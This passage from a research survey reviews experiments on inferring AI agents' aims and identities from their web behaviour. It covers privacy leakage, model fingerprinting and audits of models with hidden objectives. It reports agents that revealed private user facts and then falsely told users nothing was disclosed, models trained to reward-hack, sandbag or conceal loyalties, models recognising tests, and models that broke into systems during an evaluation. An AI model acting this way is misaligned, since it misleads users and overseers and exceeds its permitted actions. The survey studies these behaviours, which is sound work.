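The 61.1% would mean little without controls. Suppose a page offers resources for clinicians, developers and educators, and an agent always opens those for developers, whoever the user is. If every test user were a developer, the agent would seem to reveal the user's occupation in every session, even though its choice didn't depend on the user.

Shahriar and colleagues therefore ran each task with every possible value of the private fact. The agent in this example would always match a developer but never a clinician or an educator, so its average match rate would be one in three. In the actual tests, agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched the user's value and in 1.2% when it didn't. A fixed preference would have made these two rates similar.

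They also ran sessions in which the agent went straight to the second site and never saw the private fact. The difference between the two conditions gives their main measure, the Leakage Score:

score = % choosing the matching option after reading the fact − % choosing it without the fact

The agent that always opens the developers' collection scores 100 − 100 = 0 with a developer and 0 − 0 = 0 with anyone else. The six models' average scores ranged from 53.4 to 65.7 percentage points.

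A third control is the general option, which also completes the task. If the page had only the three occupational collections, the agent would have to open one, and the matching one might be the only sensible choice. The general option lets it finish the task without revealing anything. Knowing the private fact made agents less likely to take this option, which they chose in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that had not seen the fact.

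Shahriar and colleagues also shuffled the options for each session, so an agent that always clicked the same position would have matched the fact only about 17.9% of the time. They replaced any revealing words in the first site's address with a code, which meant the agent had to read the page to learn the fact.

The general option completes the task but may serve the user less well. A nurse who asks for relevant resources could reasonably prefer the clinicians' collection, so the 61.1% may partly reflect how the agents weighed usefulness against the privacy instruction. Their reasoning matters for judging their conduct, but the website's operator learns the same thing whatever the reason.

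### How much the website can conclude

Suppose that a third of the users are clinicians, a third developers and a third educators, and that every agent has read its user's occupation on another site. If an agent opens the clinicians' collection, applying Bayes' rule to the two rates from the rotation test gives a probability of 61.1 / (61.1 + 1.2 + 1.2), or about 96%, that its user is a clinician.

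In practice, a website's operator doesn't know whether an agent has read such a fact. Suppose only one agent in ten has, and the others choose a specific collection in 12.8% of visits, split evenly among the three. If an agent chooses the clinicians' collection, the probability that its user is a clinician is then about 56%. Agents that haven't read such a fact choose a specific collection less often, but there are enough of them to account for most visits to the clinicians' collection. These calculations apply AgentTell's overall averages to one page, although results differ widely between types of fact.

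Agents often revealed personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as a document the user owned. The average Leakage Score was 83.0 for these, compared with 2.6 for the user's bank and 2.8 for their health provider. With health providers, agents chose to enter the information by hand in 88.1% of sessions. The bank and health provider scores may be lower because the instruction explicitly mentioned other accounts, which made choosing a bank or health provider a more obvious breach than opening a guide for a particular subscription plan.

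Scores also depended on whether the task on the first site required the fact. The average was 70.7 when it did and 32.0 when the agent could complete the task using other details on the page. GPT-5.6 Luna's score for occupation was 100 when the task was to report the user's job title and department, and 44.4 when it was to find out when a professional registration expired. The agents' written notes help to explain the difference. They contained the private fact in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and in 25.5% of the others. Once the fact was in the notes, agents revealed it at similar rates in both groups, 81.3% and 84.8%.

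The agents' notes did not reliably predict what they would do next. In 1,383 sessions, an agent wrote before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, and in 56.7% of these it then chose the matching option. In about a third of all the sessions where the agent revealed the fact, it told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal information. Claude once opened the guide for the user's subscription plan and said that it had used the plan's name only internally, to find the right guide. An investigator with access to an agent's notes and messages would still need the website's log to know what the agent had disclosed.

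All the sites were simple, fictional pages on the researchers' own machines, and the harness kept the agent's full history between sites. Shahriar and colleagues point out that results may differ with a harness that summarises or clears this history. They also didn't test how long a fact continues to influence an agent when other tasks come in between.

### Why disguise would change the results

These experiments recovered a good deal of hidden information. That is compatible with Zerhoudi and colleagues' conjecture that a private instruction could account for any trace, because the experiments tested only how agents usually behave. An agent with an ordinary request about depression visits sites about depression, and nobody in either study told an agent to browse as if it had a different request.

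The agents in AgentTell were told to protect the user's privacy, but not how. An operator could add a rule to choose the general option whenever a page has one. If every agent followed this rule, agents working for clinicians, developers and educators would all produce the same log entry, which would reveal nothing about the user's occupation. A research agent's visits are harder to disguise because the agent has to consult some sources on its subject. Jeong and colleagues report that protective measures, such as adding decoy requests or avoiding distinctive sites, made their attacks 29% less effective on average.

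The observer also needs examples from the right type of agent. In Jeong and colleagues' formal description of the method, the same agent produces both the observer's examples and the traces the observer later tries to explain. A real observer would first have to find out which agent a stranger was using, and examples from the wrong agent might be less helpful.

### Topic and purpose

Even a perfect reconstruction would give the observer only the request, not why the user made it. Suppose an internet provider correctly infers that a user asked about the signs of depression and how to get professional help. The user may be unwell or worried about a friend, but could also be a teacher preparing a lesson or a company that wants to advertise to people with depression. If all of them typed the same words, their agents would have no reason to visit different sites, so a longer list of domains would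 not help the observer tell them apart.

The model may still include a motive in its reconstructions, because one of the five examples in its prompt begins "You would like to buy a dehumidifier". Many people who look up dehumidifiers want to buy one, so that is a sensible guess from a list of sites about them, but a landlord dealing with a tenant's complaint or a shop studying its competitors could leave the same list. The motive would then come from the model's assumptions about people in general, and OBELS would count it as a success whenever the user was typical.

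Similarly, an agent's choice on a website may not show who its user is. In AgentTell, an agent that opened the clinicians' collection had usually read that its user was a clinician, because the researchers had put that fact on the first site. On a real website, the user might be a student who told the agent to open that collection, or a publisher who wanted to know what was in it.

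## Experiments: identifying the model and software behind a session

An agent may click an option because of how its developers built it rather than anything its user wants. Two agents given the same request can leave different traces if they run on different models or in different harnesses. Fingerprinting uses these differences to identify the model or software behind a session. An observer who overlooks them will mistake some of an agent's habits for its user's aims.

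### Fourteen models in one harness

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks in the same harness, which showed them only screenshots. In 600 of the tasks, the agent had to answer a question using Wikipedia. In the other 450, it had to find the Amazon product that best matched a description and put it in the basket. A script recorded and timed clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes. From each session the researchers calculated 41 features, such as the delay before the first action, the average gap between clicks and the share of clicks that landed on links. They then tested whether a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, could identify the model behind sessions it had not seen before.

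They measured success with the F1 score, as Cohen and colleagues did for reconstructed goals. Suppose the test includes 75 sessions from each model, and the classifier attributes 80 sessions to model A, 60 of them correctly. The classifier has found 80% of A's sessions, and 75% of its attributions to A are correct, so its F1 score for A is 77%.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report a best score of 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions, but their full results include 97% for Qwen3.5-27B on the other set. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. Random guessing would score about 7%. Averaged over all the models, scores on the four task sets ranged from 73% to 79%.

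Timing was the most informative kind of feature, so a shop that treats a long pause on a product page as a sign of interest is partly measuring the model's speed. A model's ability had little effect on how easy it was to identify. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, was easier to identify than Claude Opus 4.6, although on one set of questions it answered under 3% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88%.

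Identification would be harder on a real website. The test had equal numbers of sessions from every model, which no site operator can expect. In the example above, the classifier wrongly attributes 20 of the other models' 975 sessions to A, or about 2%. If A accounted for only 1% of a site's agent visits, only 28% of the attributions to A would be right at the same error rate. Short visits are also hard to classify. The average F1 score was 12% after five recorded events, 27% after ten, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An agent that opens a pricing page and leaves may produce fewer than ten events.

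These scores come from a closed-set test, in which the classifier could assume that every session came from one of the 14 listed models. It would give a session from any other model the name of the listed model it most resembled, much as goal recognition picks a wrong goal when the true one is missing from the list. In an open-set test, the classifier must also detect when a session comes from an unlisted model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time. They measured how often the classifier rated a session from the missing model as less familiar than one from a listed model, which would happen half the time by chance. For most models the result was above 60%, and the best was 84%, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was very easy to identify when it was listed, scored only 38% on one shopping set, so its sessions usually looked more familiar than those of the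 listed models.

### The harness, the task and the instructions

The fingerprint depends on both the model and the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use, which also gives the model the text of the page. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness had average F1 scores of 80% to 83%. Classifiers trained on one harness and tested on the other scored 10% to 21%, where guessing would have scored about 17%. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the scores back up to 74% to 81%. A site can therefore recognise a model in several harnesses if it has labelled examples from each.

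Changing the task also weakened the fingerprint. Classifiers trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 41% and 50% on the other set, compared with 75% to 79% on their own. Classifiers trained on one website and tested on the other scored 30% or less. The task therefore affects the trace, which helps anyone trying to infer objectives. But sessions can also differ because of the site, the model or the harness, so an observer can attribute a difference to the task only if those three are the same.

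The wording of the instructions also affects identification. When four models received a prompt that specified how to do the shopping, the average score of a classifier trained on sessions with the ordinary prompt fell from 92% to 44%. A classifier trained on sessions with the new prompt scored 96%, so the models still followed the same procedure in recognisably different ways.

### Six agent systems on a test website

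Kang and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of the harness because three of their six agent systems (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The other three, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, each ran their own company's model. Every system visited the test website 30 times, with instructions to go through seven pages in order and interact once with each. Thirty people did the same, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. Kang and colleagues then trained a classifier on each kind of evidence separately and on all of it together.

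| Evidence | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | Identified crawlers almost perfectly, but people poorly |
| Settings of the encrypted connection | 77% | Set Browser Use and Skyvern apart, but never identified Gemini |
| Request headers | 82% | Also set AutoGen apart, but never identified Gemini |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 100% | Separated all six agent systems and people |
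| All four | 100% | The same |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which don't run the page's script and so produce no such events. Connection settings and headers were most useful early in a visit, before the agent had done much on the page. Using all the evidence, the classifier reached an F1 score of over 60% after three requests.

The 100% comes from only 30 sessions per system. Even with no errors in 30 sessions, the true error rate for a system could be almost 10% at 95% confidence, assuming future sessions resemble these. Every visitor also had the same task, on a site built to bring out differences. The people all used a researcher's laptop, so the connection evidence that identified them may partly reflect that one computer. These systems were easy to tell apart under these conditions, but the experiment does not show that a busy shop could identify every agent that visits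 it. Fingerprints also change as products change, so a classifier needs new examples regularly.

Some of the differences could easily be mistaken for differences in aims. The ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern agents left out the last page in all 30 visits. Kang and colleagues say this is probably because these agents list all the pages before they start and tend to drop the final one. If that page had held delivery information, a shop might have concluded that none of these agents' users cared about delivery. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the mouse was over a panel. The ChatGPT agent took about 700 seconds in seven of its visits, but it probably spent much of that time waiting or reasoning rather than studying the pages.

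*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found similar habits when it compared seven agent products with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. Several products had the same browser settings, but they differed in whether they typed or pasted text, how they scrolled, and whether the mouse travelled to a button or jumped straight to it.

### Clicks that depend on the page's code

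Agents also differ in which parts of a page they use for the same task. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of an Austrian news site and tested three models on it in the same harness, Browser Use. They also tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that works from screenshots. In four tasks, the agent could reach the subscription page through a strip at the bottom of the screen, a link in the header or banners at the sides.

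| Agent | Bottom strip | Header link | Side banners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The side banners got no clicks because of how they were coded. Nitu and colleagues removed the bottom strip and drew the words "Order Now" on the banner image, and still no agent clicked it. When they placed a real button over the image, the three models in Browser Use clicked a banner in 19 of 30 runs, always the one on the left. An advertiser comparing the two versions would see what looked like a large rise in interest, although the users' requests had not changed.

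Responses to a cookie notice varied just as much. The models were asked to summarise an article on a page with a notice that they could have ignored. Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies in every run, while GPT-4o never did. If a site logged these clicks as users' privacy choices, its data would reflect which model each user had rather than what the user preferred.

The same was true of some choices that cost money. When the task left the type of subscription open, Claude chose the cheapest in 24 of the 30 runs in which it subscribed, while Gemini chose the most expensive in 20 of 27. In another task, the user asked the agent to enter any competition on the newspaper's site. The site's prize draw for a trip required a subscription, so GPT-4o and Claude bought one in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. The newspaper would have gained a subscriber who had asked only to enter a competition.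 These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

### Purchases that the user did not specify

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what models prefer when the user has expressed no preference. The researchers asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person from a simulated shop, which displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random so that a product's place on the page was unrelated to its quality.

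Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular fitness watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. If half of a shop's agent visitors switched from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4, and they behaved as in this experiment, the watch's share of purchases would rise from 25% to 35% even if users' preferences stayed the same.

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the two in the middle and Gemini the two on the right. According to the researchers' statistical model, Claude would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a page. An update could also change these preferences. The preview version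 of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top.

The newest models almost never chose a product that broke a user's explicit requirement, such as a budget, a colour or a brand. Allouah and colleagues also found that telling a model to prioritise price made it more sensitive to price. A purchase is therefore good evidence of what the user asked for, but the shop doesn't know which of the product's features the user mentioned. If an agent buys a black coffee grinder for $140, the user may have set a limit of $150 and left the colour to the model, or insisted on black and not cared about the price.

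The seller's wording can also decide a purchase. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered models two closely matched products and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of these sentences each led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An agent that picks the more expensive of two coffee machines may be responding to such a sentence rather than to a user who wants better quality.

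A strong habit can even look like indifference. If a model always picks the first option and the shop alternates the order, each product wins half the time, as Buecheler and colleagues point out. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined experiments in which models chose between the same two texts in both orders, and found that order alone decided 8% to 84% of choices, depending on the run.

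Position also influences people's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), human participants favoured early positions far more than most of the models did. A shop may already correct for this when it interprets people's clicks, but the same correction won't suit agents, because their preferred position depends on the model.

### Behavioural twins

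Behaviour can reveal which software is behind a session only if the alternatives behave differently. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how to find unauthorised AI agents on company laptops, where a detector can monitor running programs and their connections. It defines an agent's behavioural twin as the same program connected to a non-AI service. For example, a script may contact an AI provider every few seconds and run a command after each contact, while its twin does the same with a public index of Python packages. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

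Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 artificial agents and three twins. One rule, based only on behaviour, flagged any general-purpose script-running program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command line. A broader rule applied the same test to every program. The first rule caught 9 agents and the second caught 10, but both also flagged all three twins. Their own detector, which also tried to identify the service at the other end of the connection, found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the twins.

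The test was small, and the researchers built the twins to behave identically. The artificial agents used invalid passwords for the AI services, so no model replied to them. A real agent's timing depends on its model's replies, and Canale and Soulis accept that a detector using timing and traffic volume might tell real agents from ordinary scripts. This is plausible because timing was the most informative feature in the fingerprinting experiments.

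Unlike the laptop's owner, a website can't see which AI service an agent is connected to. Even that information would not reveal the agent's purpose, since a buyer and a competitor may use the same software.

### What knowing the software adds

Knowing the software still helps, because it tells an observer which likelihoods to use. Suppose a shop is visited by buyers' agents and price collectors' agents, and half of each group uses system A and half uses system B. System A skips the delivery page in 95% of visits for either purpose. System B skips it in 5% of visits for buyers and 95% for price collectors. If the shop can't tell the systems apart, it expects half of all buyers' agents to skip the page, so a skipped page is 1.9 times as likely from a price collector's agent as from a buyer's. If it can, a skipped page is no evidence of purpose when the agent uses system A, but is 19 times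 as likely from a price collector's agent when the agent uses system B. To get such figures, the shop would need to run its own tests of each system and repeat them after each update.

Identifying the software sometimes gives direct evidence of its purpose. One of the crawlers in Kang and colleagues' experiment, Heritrix, is the Internet Archive's archiving software, so it is more likely to be visiting for an archive than to make a purchase. But Browser Use or the ChatGPT agent could be working for a buyer, a competitor or a fraudster. A shop that identifies one of these products, from its habits or from a signed request, still has to infer the purpose from what the product does differently for different users.

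## Experiments: testing for objectives of the model itself

Some models favour the top row of a page whatever their users ask for. This habit can decide a purchase, but it is hardly an objective. Training could also give a model an actual objective, a result that it works towards in many situations, finding another route when one is blocked. Reading the system prompt and the user's request might not reveal this objective, because no user or operator would have asked for it. Researchers have tested whether behaviour can reveal such objectives, often using agents they trained themselves.

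### An agent that seemed to seek a coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end. Once the agents reached it reliably, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

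On the original levels, seeking the coin and moving right produce the same moves, so even unlimited recordings of those levels would not have distinguished the two objectives. Changing the environment distinguished them, as with Amin and Singh's agent in a maze.

The agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, still moving right. But the critic, the part of the same system that estimates how promising each situation is, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

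Counting collected coins would have been misleading too. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that had the same fault but still got the coin in 59% of levels. A program that ignored the coin and chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%, because coins often lie on the way.

The fault depended on details of the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents sought it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. An outside observer rarely knows such details, and two agents that behave alike in familiar conditions may have learned different things.

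### Maps and plans inside a language model

An observer who has a language-model agent's prompt knows what the agent is supposed to do, but not whether it is actually working towards that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. The agent saw a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. In one set of runs, it chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest.

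They also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, but they would expose an agent that habitually moved in one direction, like the agents in CoinRun. The model did about equally well on every version.

Arghal and colleagues also tested how the agent responded to keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training, though they did not test this explanation. This tendency, which they found from behaviour alone, is the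 closest thing in their study to an objective of the model's own.

The agent's behaviour was less informative about why it made mistakes, since poor navigation can look like a different goal. So the researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They trained probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from these numbers. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid, giving a rough map of the model's representation of the grid. The map was correct for about 70% of squares. It often blurred the walls, but its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

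On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent was often heading for the right goal but had an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. Some of the matches between its moves and the decoded map could be coincidence, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the decoded map predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, possibly because it showed an imprecisely represented position as a single square.

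Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe got the next action right in 66% of cases, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. Longer plans, however, were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are insufficient because they can't distinguish a lack of ability from the lack of a goal, and because a system with a different goal could follow instructions for as long as doing so served that goal. Their probes help with the first problem but much less with the second, because the researchers trained them to find things they already knew were on each grid, such as the goal square named in the prompt. Such probes cannot discover a goal nobody has thought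 of. The causal evidence is also weak. Replacing activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers did it in all the model's layers at once, so being able to read a map of the grid in one layer doesn't prove that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

### Audits of models with something to hide

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had been trained to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of auditors identified the objective.

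Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator, which could talk to the model, search data and use tools to examine the model's internals. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%.

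AuditBench extends the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and wrote down ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

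| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus making the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus making the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the investigator. Without this help, the three techniques did no better than conversation.

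The success rate of conversation alone varied widely between behaviours. An investigator limited to conversation identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely discovered that a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor has little reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to ask. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

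Tools that use the model's internals did worse overall than the best of those that didn't, but this ranking may reflect the tools available. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way to steer a model towards honesty. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, this method raised the success rate from 42–44% without steering to 83–91%. Those models are easier to audit than those trained on conversations. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

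Some failures may occur simply because the model doesn't reliably show its hidden behaviour. Before testing a method that retrains a small part of a model, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The method worked on all seven, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

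Behavioural audits can also miss a concealed objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly serve a particular party. Auditors without access to the models' internals never detected the loyalty unless they knew which party it was.

Looking harder for hidden behaviour can also produce more false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. The auditors wrongly accused all three innocent models and classified only one of the five correctly, or two once they could also train the models. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. The false accusations arose partly because the opposing team had given the innocent models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A website operator who treated every unexplained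 habit as evidence of a hidden objective would make the same mistake.

### Objectives that change during a run

Audits look for an objective that stays the same, but an agent may also drift from its objective as it works. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt told an agent to minimise carbon emissions, for example, while news articles and emails from stakeholders argued for higher profits without ordering it to change its goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the prompt stated the goal plainly, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with emissions as the goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit. A prompt that insisted on the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

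In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted in the second. They were also worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares after the switch, but in the hardest setting it kept so many of the ones it had bought earlier that it scored 0.72 for inaction.

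Models probably drift because they continue patterns in their own history. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

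These models date from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test under pressure with models released in 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift. But when these models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, many continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An orchestrating program that hands one agent's history to another could therefore pass on an objective that nobody assigned.

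The opposite error also occurred. Menon and colleagues reversed the agent's goal in the system prompt halfway through some runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the original goal. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

The early part of a trace may therefore misrepresent the later part, either because the objective changed or because the agent was slow to follow a change in its instructions. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions on a shop's site that are each twice as likely from a price collector as from a buyer, followed by ten that are each twice as likely from a buyer. If an observer treats all 40 actions as independent evidence about a single objective, the odds are about a million to one in favour of a price collector, although the last ten actions alone favour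 a buyer by about 1,000 to 1. An observer who divides the trace can notice the change, but has less evidence about each part and has to decide where to divide it.

A related problem arises when an agent does not undo steps it took towards a goal the user has since dropped. If a buyer's agent fills a basket and the user then asks only for a price comparison, the agent may leave the basket full. To the shop, the full basket would look like a sign that the user still intends to buy.

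### Behavioural or internal evidence

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) opens its case for behavioural testing with two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An observer can tell them apart by watching the negotiation, but not from the result alone. The same is true of two shopping agents that both lead to a purchase, one by recommending whatever has the highest rating and the other by working out what the user likes.

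An outcome such as a purchase doesn't identify an agent's strategy, so a behavioural test also measures some feature of agents' actions that differs whenever their strategies differ. To find such a feature, the tester varies the environment and observes what changes. Cherep and colleagues describe a system that intercepts web pages on their way to an agent and alters prices, ratings or persuasive messages. Because everything else stays the same, the tester can attribute a different choice to the alteration. Shopping agents tested this way were far more sensitive than people to all of these factors.

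Cherep and colleagues regard the study of a model's internals as complementary to behavioural tests, since it can show how a model produces a pattern that those tests have found. But they argue that findings about internal mechanisms are difficult to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. The critic in CoinRun illustrates this difficulty, because it gave a high value to the wall, yet the agent ran through it.

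Arghal and colleagues' concern about concealment still applies, because a behavioural test can separate two agents only if they act differently in some situation that the tester creates. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers would have passed any test that did not include one. The better steering method suggests that internal evidence might reveal an objective before the triggering situation arises, but that method was tested on models with deliberately implanted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than objectives that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

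Both kinds of test face the difficulty that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

More realistic tests may reduce this difficulty, though it is unclear by how much. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Their measure of how closely its tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Either the models were not changing their behaviour much in response to the artificial tests, or they could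 still recognise the improved ones as tests.

### What a website could learn

A website's operator can't read a model's activations, retrain it or rewrite its prompt, and usually doesn't know what the user asked for. Even an investigator who could question a model at length usually missed its hidden behaviour.

A website can change its pages to test an agent's objectives, much as Langosco and colleagues changed the levels in CoinRun. It may also receive visits from the same model on behalf of thousands of users. Those users make different requests, so a tendency that appears in nearly all the visits probably comes from something they share, such as the model, the harness or the operator's standing instructions.

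Suppose a shop adds an optional sign-up form for a loyalty card, and agents running on one model keep filling it in. The shop could run its own agent with the same model and harness, instructed only to buy something. If this agent also fills in the form, the operator's instructions are probably not the cause, and repeating the test with another harness would help show whether the harness or the model is. The shop could then move the form several clicks away. If agents go out of their way to reach it, their behaviour looks more like pursuing an objective than a habit of completing any form they see.

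Such an experiment would reveal a tendency of the model, but not the reason for a particular visit, since a user who collects loyalty cards could have asked the agent to get one. Finding no tendency would be weak evidence that the model has no objective of its own, because the shop would have tested only the situations that its pages can create. A model may behave differently elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation.

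## Observation: human direction and autonomy among the agents of Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It is useful for testing autonomy attribution outside the laboratory because it has a large public record of deployed agents whose instructions are private.

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment and vote on each other's posts. They usually run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working in the background on its owner's machine. The owner describes the agent's character and rules in text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files stay on the owner's side and that nobody can read them from Moltbook. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, reads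 the feed, and may comment or post. It therefore has instructions from both its owner and the platform before anyone prompts it.

### Who was behind the accounts

Within days, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reports that a key in the site's public code let outsiders read and change every table, and that people could post as "AI agents" with a simple web request. 404 Media reported that anyone could take over an agent and post whatever they wanted. An observer can't even be sure that an agent wrote any given post from those first days.

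After Moltbook fixed the database, people could still post on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, points out that agents must solve a puzzle before posting, but a person can solve it by hand or have a language model do it. The study found two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

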